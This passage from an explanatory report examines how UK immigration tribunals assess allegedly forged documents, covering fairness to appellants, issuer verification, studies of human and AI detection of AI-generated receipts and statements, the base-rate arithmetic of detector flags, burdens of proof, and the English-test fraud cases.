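The Upper Tribunal took the second course in a case it decided on 7 May 2026, in which a third party had deceived the tribunal without the named applicants' knowledge. It gave notice that it would consider the false evidence and refused an application to withdraw. In February 2025 it had approved a consent order, an agreement between the parties. The judge set that order aside and declared the proceedings a nullity, meaning they had no legal effect.

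### When a visa officer alleges deception

Accusations of forgery often begin with the official who decides the application, before any judge is involved. The Upper Tribunal's *R (on the application of Kaur) v Entry Clearance Officer (New Delhi)* (2026) deals with fairness at that stage. Gurjit Kaur, an Indian citizen, had visited the UK on a visa granted in 2023 and gone home as required. In October 2024 she applied to visit again and included a statement from HDFC Bank in her name. A visa officer checked with the bank, which said the statement was not genuine. The officer refused the visa for deception on 1 November. Under the immigration rules, officers would then have to refuse her further applications for ten years.

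Her solicitors objected that the officer had not told her about the concern before deciding, and said that a local consultant had prepared the application. The Home Office agreed to reconsider. Kaur then tried to cancel that application by requesting a refund, and made a new one without the HDFC statement. On 20 January 2025 the Home Office refused both. It pointed out that her original form did not mention an agent, and that the accompanying statement of purpose had her name at the bottom.

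Kaur applied for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether an official acted lawfully and does not normally decide the facts afresh. A chance to reply before the official decides is therefore especially valuable. Her barrister argued that the officer should have told her of the provisional finding and invited a response, which lawyers call a "minded to" process. The Home Office replied that it had no such duty in visa cases. It added that, even if it did, the first refusal had told her about the allegation, and it had considered her explanation before refusing her a second time.

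The Upper Tribunal held that fairness generally requires notice and a chance to respond before the decision when two conditions are met: the applicant could not reasonably have been expected to know the reasons for the accusation, and a finding of deception would lead to mandatory refusal of future applications. An applicant might not know, for example, about a bank's private reply to a visa officer. Before hearing the applicant's explanation, the officer can't assume that the applicant forged the statement and so already knew it was false.

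A party can reply to the evidence against them and still not be believed. Shortly before the hearing in October 2025, Kaur produced an undated letter from an immigration firm in India. The firm wrote that an employee it had since dismissed had submitted the forged statement without Kaur's knowledge. The judge refused to admit the letter, partly because it was more than a month late without an adequate explanation and the Home Office had good reason to dispute its account.

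To show that a decision rested on a mistake of fact, a party needs evidence that is "uncontentious and objectively verifiable". The Upper Tribunal applied this requirement, from a 2004 Court of Appeal case, to both Kaur and Gjini. The Home Office's checks on Gjini's documents met it, but the firm's letter in Kaur's case did not. Kaur's barrister argued that the letter showed what Kaur could have produced if the officer had asked her first. If the officer had asked in October 2024, the Home Office could have questioned the firm soon after it prepared the application.

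## Testing whether a document is genuine

Someone still has to find out whether a document is genuine after both sides have seen it and had a fair chance to answer it. A bank statement is genuine if the bank issued it and nobody has altered it since. A genuine document can still be misleading. For example, a registry may issue a real birth certificate based on false information from the parents.

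Some checks compare the document with a record someone else holds. Others look for flaws in the document or in the account of the person relying on it.

| Check | What it can show | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the bank or registry named on the document | Whether the issuer has a matching record | A separate enquiry for each document, often with a long wait abroad | The issuer may misfile an entry, give a vague answer or not reply |
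| Comparing it with other records | Contradictions with tax data, earlier applications or other people's documents | Low for the Home Office, but most appellants cannot do it | Records have gaps, and a false document may contradict nothing |
| Inspecting the original | Wrong paper, printing or security features | A trained examiner and the physical document | Many documents have no security features or no paper original |
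| Inspecting the file data | Traces of who made or changed a file, and when | A few minutes with the original file | A scan does not carry the data from the earlier file, and honest people re-save files too |
| Questioning the appellant | Whether they can explain the document | A hearing, often with an interpreter | Honest people misremember, and may not know what an agent submitted |
| Detection software | Signs of editing or of AI generation | Very little per document | It misses forgeries and flags genuine documents |

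### Asking the bank or registry

The Home Office usually writes up its enquiry to an issuer as a document verification report. The report summarises someone else's answer, so its value depends on what the official asked, who replied and what they said.

The Upper Tribunal (2025) examined one of these reports closely in *UI-2025-002357*. Nicholas Kofi Afrane had applied for a family permit as the stepson of a European citizen, and he used a Ghanaian birth certificate to prove who his father was. The Home Office alleged that the certificate was forged. According to its verification report, dated 6 November 2023, staff had telephoned a Mr Debrah, a senior assistant registrar in Ghana, who did internal checks and replied "through official means" that the document was fraudulent.

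The Home Office never disclosed that reply. The only direct evidence it produced was a copy of the certificate stamped "not traced", dated three days before the report. The tribunal noted that whoever stamped the copy "may or may not be Mr Debrah".

"Not traced" means only that a search did not find the entry. Afrane had argued that there could be administrative reasons for this, and the report did not deal with them.

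Afrane had also produced a baptism certificate, hospital records and a letter from the registry confirming the birth certificate. The First-tier judge gave them little weight, reasoning that someone who would pay for a forged birth certificate would not hesitate to get these forged too. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the forgery that Afrane was trying to disprove. The Upper Tribunal held that the judge could not reach that conclusion when the Home Office had never alleged that the further documents were false.

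The Home Office's representative argued that the verification report was expert evidence. The tribunal disagreed, because the anonymous assistant who completed it did not claim to have exercised any judgement of their own about the certificate.

The tribunal allowed Afrane's appeal in October 2025, nearly two years after the report. It relied partly on the registry's letter, dated 10 October 2024, which confirmed that he had been on the register since December 2012 and that the certificate was genuine. The registry thus confirmed the entry eleven months after the Home Office had a stamp suggesting that the registry could not find it. Afrane submitted the letter, and a forger can supply a false letter as easily as a false certificate. But the Home Office could have checked the letter with the registry. Instead, it argued only that the new evidence was insufficient.

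The First-tier judge had also suggested a DNA test. Regardless of the state of the registry's files, a test could have shown whether the man named on the certificate was Afrane's father, but not whether that man had married the sponsor.

A bank usually gives a more definite answer than a registry, but the official still has to ask it the right question. If the dispute is about how much money the sponsor had, the bank has to compare the figures on the statement with its own records, not just confirm that the account exists. It may want the customer's consent first. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI-generated images, recommends matching the rigour of a check to the decision that depends on it. Its examples include checking a screenshot of a transfer against the ledger and confirming a notice with the institution that issued it.

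### Comparing it with other records

The Home Office can often test a claim about residence without contacting whoever issued the documents, because it has an electronic link to data from HM Revenue and Customs, which collects taxes, and the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. According to the Upper Tribunal in *UI-2025-000434*, this data covers the current tax year and the previous six. The appellant in that case relied on having lived in the UK from 2007 to 2014, so a search in 2025 would not have gone back far enough to help either side. Even for recent years, finding no record proves little about someone who had no taxable job and claimed no benefits, such as a parent at home with young children.

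A document can also be compared with other applicants' documents, as with the recycled birth certificate in Behar Gjini's appeal. In the law firm's case that the October tribunal cited, five Bangladeshi clients had relied on similar documents to apply for visit visas. Legal Futures reported that the judge found a consultancy in Bangladesh had probably helped to obtain them. But genuine statements from the same bank also look alike, so the similarity has to be in details that should differ between customers, such as a reference number or a list of transactions.

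Distrusting a whole type of document would be quicker than checking each one, but it would harm honest applicants. In a letter to the Home Office, the3million (2025), which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, recalled complaints to the Independent Monitoring Authority that the Home Office was refusing to accept statements from certain online bank accounts and payslips without a valid National Insurance number. The authority decided to take no further action. If the Home Office refused such statements, an applicant who banks only online might have no acceptable proof of where they lived.

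### Inspecting the original

A physical identity document is harder to imitate than a picture of one. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several publicly available families of image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana. They could copy the general look of an identity document but not its "structural and forensic authenticity". He concluded that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that could pass forensic examination. According to a summary by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, the models failed to reproduce fine details of the material, manufacturing and security features, and produced unstable lettering and overly smooth textures.

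The lettering and textures may improve with the next model. The physical features are a more lasting obstacle, because an image model produces an image, not a plastic card with a chip in it. Physical checks help an official who can handle a residence card, but not a judge looking at a photograph of it in a PDF bundle. They are also little use for money transfer receipts, which often have no security features, or for bank statements that the customer downloaded rather than received on paper.

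### What people notice

Most research on whether people can spot AI fakes has used faces or everyday photographs. Those results don't carry over to a bank statement, where the things to check are details such as matching account numbers rather than skin or shadows. Results from software that tries to recognise AI-written prose don't carry over either. The experiments below used documents, except where noted.

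*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) is a small study, but it comes closest to the work of an immigration judge. The researchers started with 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one of them, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents replaced his identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants, producing 134 altered documents, but left the amounts and dates unchanged. Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's documents as if for an ordinary loan, without knowing they had been altered.

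The reviewers returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "Clear". Only 14 (10.6%) contained a concern that the researchers could trace to an actual alteration. All 14 were about mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of 23 judgements when it was inside a single document, but in only 5 of 78 when finding it required comparing two documents. They raised no valid concern in the other 31 files, where the researchers knew of no mismatch.

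The reviewers' comments on appearance were no help. They thought some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features. None of them mentioned that the original holder's name was still in the bookmarks of the payslip files, although their software may not have displayed it.

Three reviewers are far too few to give a reliable rate for a whole profession. The study contained no genuine files, so it cannot show how often these reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. Each earned $25 or $30 for the whole task, which may not have encouraged much care, and the researchers work for a company that develops products for detecting document fraud. Still, the reviewers had relevant experience and missed most of the known mistakes in the files. A judge deciding an appeal on the papers has a similar task and no more access to the bank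 than the reviewers had.

People did better in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of receipts. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and its image generator to make 935 receipts, and mixed them with 300 real ones. Thirty people each rated about 100 receipts for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a score of 3 or less as a judgement that the receipt was fake. By that measure, people caught 77% of the AI receipts and wrongly flagged 12% of the real ones.

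Nobody in this study directly answered the question "is this fake?", and the result depends heavily on which scores the researchers counted as suspicion. If they had also counted a score of 4, people would have caught 93% of the fakes but flagged 31% of the genuine receipts.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether 136 people without forensic training could tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Each person saw 20 images, half of them real, and could answer "unsure". The images showed everyday evidence such as damaged cars and spoiled food, and only one of the ten categories, receipts and lists, was documents. In that category, people wrongly rejected 51% of the real images, slightly more than if they had tossed a coin, and accepted 29% of the fakes.

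Across all ten categories, the results depended mostly on which model made the image. People caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Taking longer did not help. The quickest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were 72% accurate, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 61% accurate. People probably spent longest on the images they could not work out.

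People have also done no better than guessing at spotting documents edited with a newer model. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study that used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to alter details such as totals and dates in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. The 77% that Zhang and colleagues found for the older model was for receipts generated entirely by AI. A small edit leaves most of a genuine document in place, so the type of forgery may explain some of the difference.

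Some professionals are more confident. In *Expenses fraud*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, one contributor says, "I’ve yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me." That may be true, but he would not know about any receipt that had fooled him.

### What software detects

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen forgery than to a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

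*AIForge-Doc* (2026) used AI to alter numbers in receipts and forms, then ran existing detectors on the altered documents. TruFor, which looks for signs of editing in images, scored 0.751, compared with 0.96 on an older set of altered images. DocTamper, which was built for documents, scored 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test set. GPT-4o scored 0.509, about the same as guessing. The study did not cover forged signatures or documents made entirely by AI.

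These drops could have been due to the newer editing methods or to the documents themselves. To separate the two, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, used the same models and settings to make AI versions of 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs, then tested six detectors. The average AUC was about 7 percentage points lower for documents. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images, one of the best detectors caught 73% of the fake ordinary photographs and 59% of the fake documents.

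Fu and colleagues then built a larger test with about 27,000 AI-generated or AI-edited document images and tried nine existing detectors. Each part of the test had equal numbers of real and fake documents, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors' average scores ranged from 51% to 70%. A detector called PROBE was right 99.5% of the time on documents generated by the model Seedream 4.5, but only 51.2% of the time on those from GPT-Image-2. A tribunal using PROBE could not tell from a document which of these accuracy rates applied.

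The detectors did worst on edited versions of documents that had only ever existed as files, such as an invoice downloaded from a website. When the edits were made with Google's Nano-Banana-2, none of the nine detectors was right more than 51% of the time, and one was right only 17.5% of the time. Training a detector on documents raised its average over the whole test to 85%, but it still scored exactly 50% on these files. Many of the bank statements in immigration appeals have also only ever existed as files.

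Gardella (2025), in *Scanned documents forensics*, explains that many forensic tools can fail on scanned pages because they rely on how a digital camera works. A camera records colour through filters arranged in a pattern that repeats every two pixels, and some tools look for breaks in that pattern. A scanner arranges its filters differently, so its images never had the pattern. Other tools look for areas of unusual visual noise and can mistake the blank white part of a page for one. A false detection like this could make an honest appellant's scan look forged.

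A detector's score can also be hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues found that, to keep false alarms at 5%, one detector needed a cut-off of 0.78 for parts of a page without text and 0.21 for parts full of text. A score of 0.5 would therefore be flagged only in the parts full of text. A judge could easily misread that score as a 50% chance of forgery.

General-purpose AI models can look for different clues. In Zhang and colleagues' study of receipts, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real receipts, largely by detecting prices that did not add up. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 81% and wrongly flagged 2%. Other models were of little use. Grok 4 caught nearly every fake but also flagged 90% of the real receipts, and Llama 4 Scout caught only 11% of the fakes. The researchers expect arithmetic errors to become a weaker clue as image models improve.

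Tan and colleagues found that four AI models wrongly rejected none of 200 real photographs but caught, on average, only 6% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. In that test, a flag from any of the four would have been strong evidence that an image was fake, but a pass would have been almost no evidence that it was real. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so running a second one adds less than it might seem to. People made largely different mistakes, which is a reason to use both people and models.

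Detectors are improving. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) introduced one that was 96% accurate in a general test on GPT-Image-2 images, which older detectors had misclassified. On sets of documents altered with older methods, it averaged 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the next best detector. New image models will keep appearing, and a tribunal will often receive a forgery before anyone has tested a detector on the model that made it.

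Issuers could make detection easier by marking their documents in advance. *VeriOrigin* (2026) put an invisible watermark into 100 genuine document images, then replaced a small part of each with a forged version. Its software scored 0.955 out of 1 at locating the changes, losing points both for altered areas it missed and for unaltered areas it marked. After JPEG compression, even at a high quality setting, the score fell to 0.319, and phones and email programs routinely compress images. The method also works only if the bank or registry marked the document when issuing it, so an old birth certificate without a watermark isn't suspicious.

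### What a flag is worth

Even when a detector is good, half the documents it flags can be genuine. Suppose the Home Office receives 1,000 documents, of which 50 are false, and runs a detector that catches 90% of false documents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. It would flag 45 false documents and about 48 genuine ones. These assumed figures are more favourable than many of the results above.

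The detector flags 45 of the 50 false documents and 5% of the 950 genuine ones, or about 48. So about 93 documents are flagged, and slightly fewer than half of them are false. Although the detector wrongly flags only a small share of genuine documents, there are 19 times as many of them as false ones.

The same calculation works for any detector, using odds:

odds of forgery after a flag = odds before × (share of false documents flagged ÷ share of genuine documents flagged)

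Here the odds before the flag are 50 to 950. The flag multiplies them by 90 ÷ 5, or 18, giving odds of 18 to 19, a probability of about 49%.

The next table applies the error rates from the receipt experiments to the same 1,000 documents. Because those receipts were not immigration evidence, the table shows only how much the answer depends on false alarms.

| Who or what does the checking | False documents flagged, of 50 | Genuine documents flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
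|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed detector | 45 | 48 | 49% |
| People in the study by Zhang and colleagues | 39 | 114 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same study | 49 | 67 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same study | 40 | 22 | 65% |
| People looking at receipts in the study by Tan and colleagues | 35 | 487 | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more fakes than Claude Sonnet 4 but raised fewer false alarms, so its flags would be more reliable.

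How often a flag is right depends as much on the proportion of false documents as on the detector. If 200 of the 1,000 were false, the assumed detector would flag 180 of them and 40 genuine ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. The proportion may be closer to this among documents that already have other warning signs. But nobody knows what proportion of documents in immigration appeals are false, and a software company's claim that its detector is "90% accurate" doesn't reveal it.

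A flag is more useful as a reason to make an enquiry than as a finding. In the example, officials could ask the issuers about 93 documents instead of 1,000, but would miss 5 forgeries. Suppose the issuers find no record of the 45 false documents and fail to trace 5% of the 48 genuine ones. About 47 documents would then fail both checks, and 45 of them, or 95%, would be false. This calculation holds only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. Even then, about two people would have genuine documents that failed both checks.

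### Why the issuer's answer holds up

A forger can use better software to improve the lettering, layout and arithmetic of a fake bank statement, but cannot add the account to the bank's own records. Asking the bank to confirm the account therefore remains a useful test when a new image model appears, whereas a detector needs retraining.

The check depends on reliable contact with the bank or registry, though. Officials should find the contact details themselves, since those printed on a false document may also be false. They also need a record of who replied. The Home Office could not show who had stamped Afrane's certificate, a problem that was not caused by better forgery. The check could also fail if a corrupt clerk confirms a false entry, or if a genuine certificate is based on a false registration.

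It is not always possible to check a document with its issuer. A war may have destroyed the registry, the employer on a payslip may have closed, or a bank may not answer a foreign government. In these cases, the lack of confirmation is not evidence either way about whether the document is genuine.

Checking a document with the authority that supposedly issued it can be dangerous in asylum cases. If an asylum seeker has a police report or arrest warrant from the state they fled, contacting the police there to verify it could reveal that the person is in the UK and has asked for protection. That might put them at greater risk if they had to return, or endanger relatives who stayed behind. The answer might also be worthless, because a government that persecutes someone has a reason to deny having issued the warrant.

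A judge then has to rely more on comparing documents and questioning the appellant. In the asylum appeal where the representatives uploaded their bundle on the morning of the hearing, the appellant eventually attended without a lawyer because he could not afford one. The Solicitors Journal reports that the judge heard his evidence and compared it with his asylum interview, his statements and his police documents. The judge found conflicting dates for when he had joined a political movement, and differences between a police report and the accompanying police statement. The appellant had also said late in the process, without explaining the delay, that someone had shot at him on two occasions. The judge dismissed the appeal.

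Finding these contradictions did not require contacting the police. But contradictions are less certain evidence than a bank's confirmation that it has no such account, because frightened people mix up dates and interpreters make mistakes. The method may also become less effective as AI improves, since it relies on forgers and liars being inconsistent, and software that can write one police document can write a second that agrees with it.

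## Deciding whether there was fraud

A bank's reply or a detector's score is evidence, and a judge still has to decide what it proves. Suppose an appellant uses a bank statement to show that they lived in the UK in 2020. The judge might find that the statement is too doubtful to rely on, that somebody forged it, or that the appellant knew it was forged when they used it. The appellant can lose the appeal on any of these findings, but a finding that they knew can also damage later applications.

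| Finding | Who has to prove what | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The document is unreliable | The appellant has to show that the judge can rely on it | It gets little or no weight, but other evidence may still win the appeal |
| The document is false | The Home Office has to show that it is probably false and that somebody was dishonest | The Home Office may refuse the application, even if the appellant did not know |
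| The appellant knowingly used it | The Home Office has to show that the appellant probably knew | Refusal is much easier to justify, and officials may have to refuse later visa applications |

"Probably" here means more likely than not, which lawyers call the balance of probabilities.

### Unreliable documents

The leading decision is the Immigration Appeal Tribunal's *Ahmed (Documents unreliable and forged) Pakistan* (2002), usually known as *Tanveer Ahmed*. Ahmed had claimed asylum, saying the police in Pakistan wanted to arrest him over a political murder. He produced an arrest warrant and a police report, and the first judge did not believe either was genuine. Ahmed argued that because the Home Office had called the documents forgeries, it had to prove they were.

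The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that an appellant must show that a document is reliable, as with any other evidence they put forward, and that the judge should weigh it together with everything else in the case. A document does not become reliable just because the Home Office alleges forgery and fails to prove it.

One reason for this rule is that a genuine document can contain false information. The tribunal noted that in some countries people can pay the proper office for such a certificate, and a judge who asked only whether somebody had forged it would miss this.

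Finding a document unreliable does not by itself defeat the rest of the appellant's case. Ahmed's first judge had considered whether his story could be true even if the documents were false, since people sometimes use false papers to strengthen a genuine claim. The tribunal approved of that step, although Ahmed still lost.

The rule can also work against honest appellants, because it lets a judge disregard a document that nobody has shown to be false. The Home Office had not checked Ahmed's documents in Pakistan and had not taken up his barrister's offer of more time to consider them. The tribunal held that the Home Office had no general duty to make detailed enquiries. A 2013 Upper Tribunal decision, *MJ (Singh v Belgium : Tanveer Ahmed Unaffected) Afghanistan*, kept that rule but accepted that enquiries may be appropriate in some cases, such as when a document comes from an unimpeachable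 source and is easy to verify. A UK bank that answers emails is much easier to check with than a police station in Karachi, so an appellant with a disputed bank statement can argue more strongly than Ahmed could that the Home Office should have checked.

### False documents

If the Home Office alleges forgery, it has to produce evidence. In the Asylum and Immigration Tribunal's *RP (proof of forgery) Nigeria* (2006), a Nigerian contractor for the oil company Shell had applied to visit the UK. One of her payment records had a printed date of 6 January 2005 and a stamp dated almost a year earlier. A visa officer refused her application, saying that an examination by a forgery team had left no reasonable doubt that a document was forged. The refusal was so vague that she did not realise which document the officer meant.

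The tribunal allowed her appeal. It held that an official's bare assertion of forgery carries no weight, and that the mismatched dates could have been a simple mistake. It pointed out that the refusal letter had itself misspelt "Petroleum", and nobody assumed it was forged.

Officials may not want to reveal how they detect forgeries, because forgers could learn from it. The tribunal answered that section 108 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002 allows a judge to hear such evidence in private. If the Home Office chooses not to provide any, the judge will almost inevitably infer that it has none. The same procedure might be used for evidence about how forgery-detection software works, but an appellant who cannot see that evidence would struggle to show that the software had made a mistake.

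Both decisions are out of date on the standard of proof. *Tanveer Ahmed* refers to a "higher civil standard" for forgery and *RP* to "a high degree of proof". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Muhammad Shehzad and Another* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied the ordinary balance of probabilities to an allegation of deception, following a 2008 House of Lords case. A serious accusation does not raise the standard. A judge can still consider how inherently likely the alleged conduct was, so evidence that most people in the appellant's position submit genuine statements may help the appellant.

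The Court of Appeal also said that the Home Office must first produce enough evidence of deception to call for an answer. The appellant must then offer a plausible innocent explanation, and if they do, the Home Office must overcome it. An appellant who says nothing in response to the initial evidence will often lose, even if that evidence had weaknesses they could have exposed.

The exchange works only if the judge reads the answer. In the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2024-004186*, a First-tier judge had dismissed an appeal because there seemed to be no evidence contradicting the Home Office's verification report. But the appellants had filed DNA tests and papers from a court case they had brought to make Pakistan's identity database correct its records. An Upper Tribunal judge noticed this and gave them permission to appeal.

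### Whether the appellant has to know

The EU Settlement Scheme has its own rule on false documents, EU16(a). The Home Office's caseworker guidance on "suitability", *EU Settlement Scheme* (2026), says the rule can apply whether or not the applicant knew about the deception. A refusal letter in the Upper Tribunal case *UI-2025-001915 & UI-2025-001918* told a woman, in almost the same words, that she had provided false information about her birth "whether or not to your knowledge".

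The Home Office has to show both that the document is untrue and that the applicant or a third party, such as an agent, used deception. If a clerk typed the wrong date on a certificate by mistake, the caseworker must not use EU16(a). But the mistake may still leave the applicant without proof of something the scheme requires, and the Home Office can refuse the application for that reason.

A false document can lead to refusal only if the deception is "material", meaning that without the document the applicant would not qualify or would receive a lesser status. For example, an applicant might submit a false bank statement for 2020 although their tax records already prove they lived in the UK that year. If the records are enough to earn them the same status, the statement is not material.

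Refusal must also be proportionate. The caseworker should consider how serious the deception was, how refusal would affect the applicant's family and how the applicant responded to the allegation. Whether the applicant knew about the deception is also relevant, even though the rule does not require knowledge. The guidance tells caseworkers to put the exact allegation in writing before refusing, and suggests that 14 days is usually long enough for a reply.

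Other immigration routes have different rules. If the visa officer in Gurjit Kaur's Upper Tribunal case had found only that her bank statement was unreliable, she could have applied again with better evidence instead of facing ten years of mandatory refusals.

### Two disputed bank statements

Two Upper Tribunal decisions from 2025 show how much depends on the appellant's answer. One concerned the Monese statement that had led a First-tier judge to uphold a refusal on suitability grounds. The appellant, a Polish citizen named Marta Suchocka, had used the statement as evidence that she was in the UK between June and December 2020 (Upper Tribunal, 2025).

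According to the Home Office's verification report, an official contacted Monese on 13 December 2023, and Monese replied by email the same day. The report recorded the statement as "non-genuine". The Home Office asked Suchocka to respond, and a letter in her name insisted that the statement was real. The letter explained how online accounts work and why people who cannot open an ordinary bank account use them, but it included no confirmation from Monese. The First-tier judge concluded that it failed to address the actual issue.

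Suchocka obtained permission to appeal partly because the Home Office had never produced Monese's email, only its own summary. At the hearing she said that a friend had handled everything and that she had neither written the letter nor read the verification report. She said she had a Monese account but had not contacted Monese because she did not think she had to.

The Upper Tribunal upheld the decision against Suchocka in March 2025. The summary set out the result of the enquiry clearly enough, and the First-tier judge was entitled to accept it. Nicholas Kofi Afrane later won his appeal, although the Home Office had withheld the issuer's reply in his case too. But he had a letter from the registry, while Suchocka had nothing from Monese.

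The decision contains no finding on whether Suchocka knew that the statement was false, even though she said her friend had prepared the application. According to the decision, the First-tier judge did not have to examine her other evidence of residence in detail once the Home Office had proved the statement false. This is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's current test of whether a false document is material, which depends on the evidence left after the caseworker discounts that document. The Home Office had separately decided that Suchocka's other evidence was not enough, so she might have lost anyway.

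The other decision, *UI-2023-001266 & UI-2023-001267* (Upper Tribunal, 2025), was only about whether Sarmin Sultana Sathi, a Bangladeshi citizen, knew that a Barclays statement she had used in a 2018 application was false. She accepted that it was false. The immigration rule in her case did not require her to have known, but the Home Office had rejected her innocent explanation from the start, and it accepted that it could win only by proving that she was dishonest.

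Sathi said she had supplied baby formula to a Mr Ronee, who was supposed to sell it in Bangladesh, and he had failed to pay her £5,000. To make up for this, she said, he offered to add her to his business account. She said a Mr Khan, who she believed worked for Barclays, later handed her stamped statements outside a mosque.

The Home Office argued that she must have noticed the mistakes in the statement. It was stamped in May 2018 but described something the bank had planned for April 2018 as still to come. Her name and address also appeared on transactions from before she claimed to have joined the account. The judge thought the second point had some force, but accepted that she had trusted the men and had not read the statement closely. He also doubted that a dishonest person would have submitted such a careless forgery.

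That last argument is weak by itself, since dishonest people do submit careless forgeries. One of the emails in Behar Gjini's bundle, for example, had supposedly been sent to an address that did not yet exist. The rest of Sathi's evidence was stronger. She had complained to Barclays, reported the matter to the police and asked the First-tier Tribunal to order Barclays to disclose its records, all of which could have exposed her if she was lying. She had a text message asking Khan to meet her outside the mosque, and an invoice for the baby formula. A witness described seeing Khan at a Barclays branch, where staff stamped a document for him.

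During the hearing, the Home Office suggested that the invoice was false too, then said only that Sathi had not shown it to be reliable. The judge found no sensible reason to doubt the invoice. One risk of having two standards is that a party that cannot prove a forgery can fall back on calling the document unreliable. The Home Office never produced the verification report on which it had originally based its accusation, and the judge thought it would have been in considerable difficulty if Sathi had disputed that the statement was false. He found that the Home Office had not proved dishonesty and allowed the appeals of Sathi and her husband.

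Better forgeries could make it harder to prove that a client knew a document was fake. In Sathi's case, the Home Office could at least point to a date that made no sense. If an agent gives a client an AI-generated statement with no visible mistakes, officials cannot point to errors the client should have spotted. They would need evidence of what the client asked for and what the agent told the client.

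### The English-test cases

The main precedent for accusing many people of fraud at once is the scandal over the Test of English for International Communication, whose results people used in applications for permission to stay in the UK. In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover recordings of organised cheating at test centres. Stand-ins took the speaking tests for candidates, and the centres supplied answers to the written ones.

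Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that ran the exam, reviewed its recordings of the speaking tests. Its software searched for the same voice on tests taken under different names, and two trained staff then checked each match independently. If both agreed with the software, ETS treated the voice as a stand-in's.

The Home Office's instructions for handling these cases, *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), describe two classifications. ETS classed a result as "invalid" if the voice analysis identified a stand-in, and as "questionable" if it decided that the test had not taken place under genuine conditions but could not establish from the voice that somebody else had taken it. A questionable result is weaker evidence against the individual because it may rest largely on what was happening at the test centre that day.

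The Home Office used the results to cut short people's permission to stay. In court it relied on general evidence, including statements from two civil servants that it used in every case, and on ETS's classification of the individual's test. The general evidence showed that cheating was widespread, and the classification was supposed to show that the individual had cheated.

Some early tribunals thought the connection was too weak. In one of the two cases that reached the Court of Appeal in 2016, the First-tier judge called the evidence against Muhammad Shehzad "generalised". In the other, the judge found that the evidence against Shafiul Bashar Chowdhury did not show exactly why ETS had invalidated his certificate. The Home Office's own witnesses had accepted that there could be several reasons, some not involving deception, and the judge thought a problem at the test centre might explain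 it.

The Court of Appeal held that the tribunal had taken the wrong approach to the evidence in Chowdhury's case and sent the case back. The issue was whether the Home Office had done enough to require an explanation from him, not whether he had cheated. Shehzad lost because he had no right to appeal from inside the UK. The court said that the Home Office's argument about the evidence in his case "faced difficulty", so proof of widespread cheating did not settle every individual case.

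The Upper Tribunal re-examined the evidence in *DK and RK* in March 2022. The Home Office won, and it quotes the decision at length in its instructions. The tribunal called the voice recognition process "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" and found no good reason to think that the evidence had identified the wrong people. It also rejected an earlier view that the Home Office had only narrowly produced enough evidence to require an answer from the person accused. The tribunal said that a person who merely insisted they were honest was very unlikely to succeed if ETS had identified a stand-in.

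Critics have argued that this process condemned innocent students. An all-party group of MPs chaired by Stephen Timms heard from witnesses who disputed the evidence. The criticism was about both the voice recognition and whether ETS had kept proper records of which recording belonged to which candidate. If somebody attached the wrong recording to a student's name, the student would be wrongly accused even if the voice recognition worked perfectly. The student could truthfully say that the voice was not theirs, and the Home Office would treat that as proof of cheating.

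Critics also compared the cases to the Post Office scandal, in which branch managers were convicted because of faulty accounting software. The Upper Tribunal rejected that comparison in *Varkey and Joseph* (2024). According to the Home Office, the tribunal accepted that no system is infallible but found no evidence that software faults had attributed tests to the wrong candidates.

These rulings are strong evidence that ETS's process was generally reliable, but they do not show that it made no mistakes. A wrongly accused student also has little evidence with which to rebut the accusation. The Home Office quotes a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling that consistent and apparently sincere testimony is not enough if the judge considers it in isolation. A student might produce a receipt for the journey to the test centre, or describe the exam in detail, but somebody who attended while a stand-in did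 the speaking could do the same. Early on, many of the accused could appeal only after leaving the UK, which made it even harder to gather evidence and be heard.

### What carries over to AI forgeries

The English-test cases support using general evidence of fraud alongside evidence about the individual. For a suspected AI forgery, general evidence would be useful if it concerned a particular agent, email address or consultancy. If ten clients of one agent had submitted false statements from the same bank, a judge could reasonably want an explanation from the eleventh client. The fact that AI can produce convincing bank statements does not help in the same way, because it applies equally to every appellant who submits one.

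A detector's flag differs considerably from ETS's classification. ETS compared recordings with one another and had two people check the software's results, whereas a detector usually scores a single file and may often be wrong about documents. In the immigration appeals, the closest equivalent to ETS's method is the Home Office's comparison of applications, which uncovered the recycled Bulgarian birth certificate.

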